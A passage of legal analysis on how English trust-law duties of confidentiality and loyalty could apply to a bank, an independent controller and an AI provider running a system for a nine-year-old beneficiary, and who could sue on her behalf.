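The duty of confidentiality can bind more people than the other duties, because English law may impose it on anyone who receives information knowing it is confidential. A provider that reads the daughter's school reports to improve its model could owe her confidentiality even if it is not her trustee. But it might owe her no duty of care over the lease unless its contract or a statute created one.

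Everyone who has undertaken to use power over the trust for the beneficiary owes her a duty of loyalty. The bank has plainly done this. An independent controller who agrees to approve updates to protect the beneficiaries has probably done so too, but only for those decisions. The provider's position depends on whether it kept the power to change the system. If it did, and advertised that it would use that power for beneficiaries, a court could hold it to that promise, much as the House of Lords held Boardman to the role he had taken on.

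The daughter is nine, so she cannot enforce any of this herself. In England, an adult, called a litigation friend, would have to bring the claim for her. That person would need to see the accounts, the tests and the record of changes, and should not work for the bank. Her aunt could do it if she did not want the shop herself.
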